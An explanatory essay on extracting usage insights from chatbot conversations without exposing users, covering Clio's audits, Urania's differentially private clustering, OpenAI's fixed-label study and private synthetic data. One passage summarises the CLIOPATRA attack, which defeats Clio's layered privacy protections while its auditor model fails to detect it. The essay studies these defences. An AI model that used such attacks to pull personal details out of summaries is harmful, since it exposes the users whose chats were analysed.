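The last figure does not rule out privacy failures. If groups averaged 100 chats, the average used in the paper's cost estimates, 5,000 chats would make 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. (A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 chats, which would lower this limit to about 1%.) The result also depends on the auditor being right. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly, but the private ones were ordinary descriptions with fictional private details added by the researchers, and real leaks might look different.

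Anthropic later let outsiders test the system's privacy protections. In 2026 it gave three research teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, summaries of roughly 250,000 conversations each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Staff checked every description of a group of conversations before release. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London then had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the descriptions. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

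This is better evidence than the company's own audit, but it covers only one release, and a different attack might succeed where this one failed.

### Why minimum sizes and instructions are not a guarantee

A minimum group size ensures that a description covers many accounts, but the chats from those accounts can all be about one person. If 60 people in Harlow Bend asked a chatbot about the mayor's arrest, the group would pass a minimum of 50 accounts even though every chat concerned the same man. Only the instructions and the auditor would then keep him out of the description.

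Readers can also work out small counts by subtraction, even when Clio suppresses them. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to an identifiable person. That seems fair for frustration, but the same inference would matter more if it revealed a diagnosis.

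The instructions work only as well as the model that follows them, and a new version of the model may follow them differently. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several layers could fail on the same chat. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used invented medical chats and a local copy of Clio to show that a determined attacker could defeat the layers together. They also found that the auditor was unreliable at detecting the attack and that differential privacy gave much better protection. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but too difficult to be worthwhile.

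Clio may still leak little in ordinary use, but nobody can calculate an upper limit on how much it could leak. Differential privacy provides such a limit.

### Adding differential privacy with Urania

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a version of this process in which every published result has such a limit. Urania finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private form of k-means. It then adds noise to each group's size and uses the noisy size to determine whether to keep the group. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords alone.

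The fixed list matters because a model that could choose its own words might choose "Petrie". The developer has to build the list privately too, for example by keeping only words that enough chats share. The costs of the separate steps add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_{\text{centres}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}} + \varepsilon_{\text{list}}$$

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and compared the topics it found with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The table gives the total ε for each setting.

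| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics Urania also found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Most of the loss seems to come from the private clustering, which placed some centres where there were no chats. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the number of groups fell by only 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, so the method may drop some kinds of conversation altogether, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds.

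The descriptions also became vaguer. For a chat in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system produced "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. When it scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so neither described individual chats well. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be better at noticing the lost detail.

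The guarantee covers one conversation, not one person, and at ε = 17 it is too weak to mean much in the worst case.

Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana, to make. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) cites the judges' preference as evidence of quality but does not mention that the judges were language models. Better methods may follow. *SHIP* (2026) tests its approach against several differentially private alternatives, including an improved Urania.

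### Fixed labels instead of descriptions

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler approach. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. An internal version of Privacy Filter removed identifiers, and a model then labelled each message from five fixed sets of labels, the largest containing 333, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers saw the labels but never the messages. They excluded users who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations.

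A model that can only choose labels from a list can't write Joan Petrie's name into the output, even if Privacy Filter misses it. The nurse's request would be labelled something like "work", "doing" and "edit or critique provided text", which describes millions of other messages. An unusual combination of labels could in principle single somebody out, but the study published only totals.

With a fixed list, researchers also can't discover a use they didn't think of. They have to trust the labels, since nobody can read the messages to find out why a label is wrong. Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifiers against human judgements on WildChat, whose users differ from ChatGPT's in several ways.

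OpenAI later began publishing monthly figures from the same process under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says that the company adds differentially private noise to the published statistics, but gives no ε. Noise harms the results much less here than in Urania. OpenAI samples 100,000 conversations for each month, so the count for a common label is in the thousands, and an error of ten hardly changes it.

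### What a developer can do with summaries

A developer can use summaries of user conversations to decide which training examples to write. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to text the user supplied, such as a draft email, rather than for new text. A company that had trained mainly on requests for new text could commission more editing examples without using any user's drafts.

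They can also supply test cases. In one evaluation of which tasks Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview prefers, groups of real uses informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to *Clio*, an entry in an unofficial guide to the company's report on the model.

To find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful chats, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each chat was and looked for groups of chats where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer could correct all of these errors with invented examples. However, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the auditor, and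 authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, so the privacy results above don't apply to those runs.

Badly worded questions can lead Claude to report failures that didn't happen. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each chat, it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic's guidance gives a hypothetical example in which Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and decides that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading groups on Claude's data.

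Even an accurate summary doesn't supply training examples. If a developer finds out from a summary that Claude's referral letters are too blunt, somebody still has to write example letters to train on.

### Three ways to write synthetic conversations

The simplest way to generate synthetic conversations is to show a model real chats and ask for similar ones. The real text goes into the prompt, protected only by instructions to the model and any filters the developer runs on the output.

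Suppose a developer gives the nurse's conversation to a model and asks for a new one like it. The result might be a letter about Ellen Marsh, a machine operator at a timber mill in a small town, who has epilepsy. It has a new name and number and no sentences from the original, but a neighbour who knew where it came from could still recognise Joan Petrie. Rewriting a single chat is a thorough form of redaction and has the same weaknesses. Basing the new conversation on twenty real letters would blur the details more, though the model could still copy a striking detail.

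The second method is to fine-tune a generator on the real chats with differential privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trained LLaMA models this way on people's instructions to chatbots, then used them to write many new instructions. It selected from these using a differentially private histogram, a set of noisy counts of how common each kind of real instruction is, so that the synthetic instructions had roughly the same proportions. Noise protects the real text in both the training and the counts. The final chatbot trains only on the synthetic instructions, with replies from annotators or another model.

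Private Evolution avoids training a generator at all. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted it to text, where the original version had given poor results. It runs in rounds:

1. An ordinary model writes a batch of random candidates.
2. Each real text votes for the candidate closest to it in meaning, according to an embedding model.
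3. The developer adds noise to the vote counts.
4. The developer draws candidates in proportion to the noisy counts, and the model writes variations on them.
5. The real texts vote again on the new batch.

If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the real texts, $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ the candidates and $\Phi$ the embedding model, candidate $j$ receives

$$h_j = \left|\{\, i : s_j \text{ is the candidate with } \Phi(s_j) \text{ closest to } \Phi(x_i) \,\}\right| + \text{noise}$$

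Each chat has one vote, so removing a chat changes one count by one, and a modest amount of noise hides the change. Every extra round of voting adds to the total ε.

The generator never receives real text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that a developer could therefore use a model run by a company it doesn't trust, as long as the developer does the voting on its own computers.

| Method | Where the real chats enter | What protects them |
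|---|---|---|
| Prompting with real chats | The generator's prompt | Instructions and filters, with no formal limit |
| Private fine-tuning | The generator's training, then the counts | Clipping and noise |
| Private Evolution | Only the votes | Noise in the vote counts |

The two private methods have a practical advantage over training the chatbot itself with differential privacy. Once the synthetic set exists, the developer can train any number of models on it, show it to annotators or give it to another company without increasing ε. The developer could also delete the originals, which neither redaction nor private training does by itself.

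### Quality compared with real prompts

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* reports that models trained on its synthetic instructions did about as well as models trained on the real ones. This result is encouraging for developers who mostly want to know what people ask, and it weakens the argument that training on real chats is necessary under European law.

The comparison covers only the instructions. Real chats also show how people react to an answer, whereas a synthetic user can only react to an invented answer. It is unclear how much is lost without real reactions. In the WildChat experiment by Jin and colleagues, a model improved a good deal when it rewrote old replies without access to the users' complaints, and somewhat more when it had them. A developer with good synthetic prompts might therefore get much of the benefit, but the experiment used real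 prompts, and nobody seems to have repeated it with private synthetic ones.

An average score can also hide losses. If a synthetic set covers common requests well but omits one request in a thousand, a general test with a few hundred questions will probably miss the difference.

### Secrets that carry over

Synthetic text from a generator trained without differential privacy can reveal what was in the generator's training data. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested this by planting canaries in the training data, varying how often each one appeared, and trying to tell from the synthetic text alone whether a particular canary had been there. It concluded that synthetic text can leak a significant amount of information about its source. Such membership inference is easier than recovering a secret word for word. But the 2024 paper on private instructions also found that generators trained without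 differential privacy can memorise examples and repeat them in their output, whereas the privately trained ones did not.

The most unusual canaries were the hardest to detect in the synthetic text. Researchers who attack a model directly prefer improbable strings, because a model that has memorised one assigns it an unusually high probability. But a generator seldom writes anything like such a string unprompted, so the synthetic text contains little evidence of it. A developer that tested its synthetic data with random codes could therefore conclude that the data was safer than it is. Joan Petrie's letter is more worrying than a random code, because most of it looks like any other referral letter and a generator is likely to write something similar.

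### Rare needs and unusual phrasing

The same finding suggests the main weakness of all these methods, which is that they remove much of what developers hope to learn from real users. Text that few people write has little influence on the output, which protects secrets but also causes this loss. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't find rare patterns, even ones with serious consequences.

Suppose the nurse had also asked whether someone with epilepsy can safely go on working near saws. Few people ask this, and a wrong answer could lead to someone losing a hand. In a sample of 250,000 chats with a minimum group size of 50, a topic has to make up at least one chat in 5,000 to appear at all. That share is large at ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and one in 5,000 of those is more than 500,000.

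Private voting has a similar threshold. Take 100,000 candidates and one round at ε = 1, with noise from the Laplace distribution, a standard choice. The chance that noise alone gives a candidate at least $v$ votes is

$$P(\text{noise} \ge v) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-v}$$

If three chats ask about epilepsy and saws and all vote for the same candidate, about 2,500 candidates with no real votes will look at least as popular. With 12 votes, the expected number of such candidates falls to 0.3. The question would therefore need about a dozen votes to stand out, and more if the votes were split between several candidates.

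Private Evolution also depends on the generator writing something close to the real chats. According to the 2023 paper, capable models should do this often enough for the voting to work. That is plausible for referral letters, but less so for new slang or a product released last week. If no candidate mentions saws, the nurse's question will count as a vote for the nearest candidate, perhaps a general question about epilepsy, and the developer will not learn that anyone asked about saws.

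Even when synthetic conversations keep the topics of the originals, they lose some of the phrasing. People often type to chatbots in lower case, leave out words and paste in parts of tables, but a model asked to write a user's message tends to write a tidy one. Private fine-tuning should preserve more of the users' phrasing than Private Evolution, because it trains the generator on real messages, but the generator will mostly learn habits that many users share.

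More data helps a great deal, because the noise in the votes doesn't grow with the number of chats. A question that gets three votes from a million chats would get about 300 from 100 million. Large companies can therefore recover needs that are rare as a share of all chats but still belong to hundreds of people. A hospital with 5,000 conversations can't, and no one can recover a need that only one person has expressed, because the noise is there to hide what any one person said.

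A developer could fill some of the gaps with chats from people who have agreed to share them, or ask specialists to write the difficult cases. An occupational physician, for example, would probably think of the saws. But neither source would reliably supply questions that nobody at the company and none of its volunteers had thought to ask.
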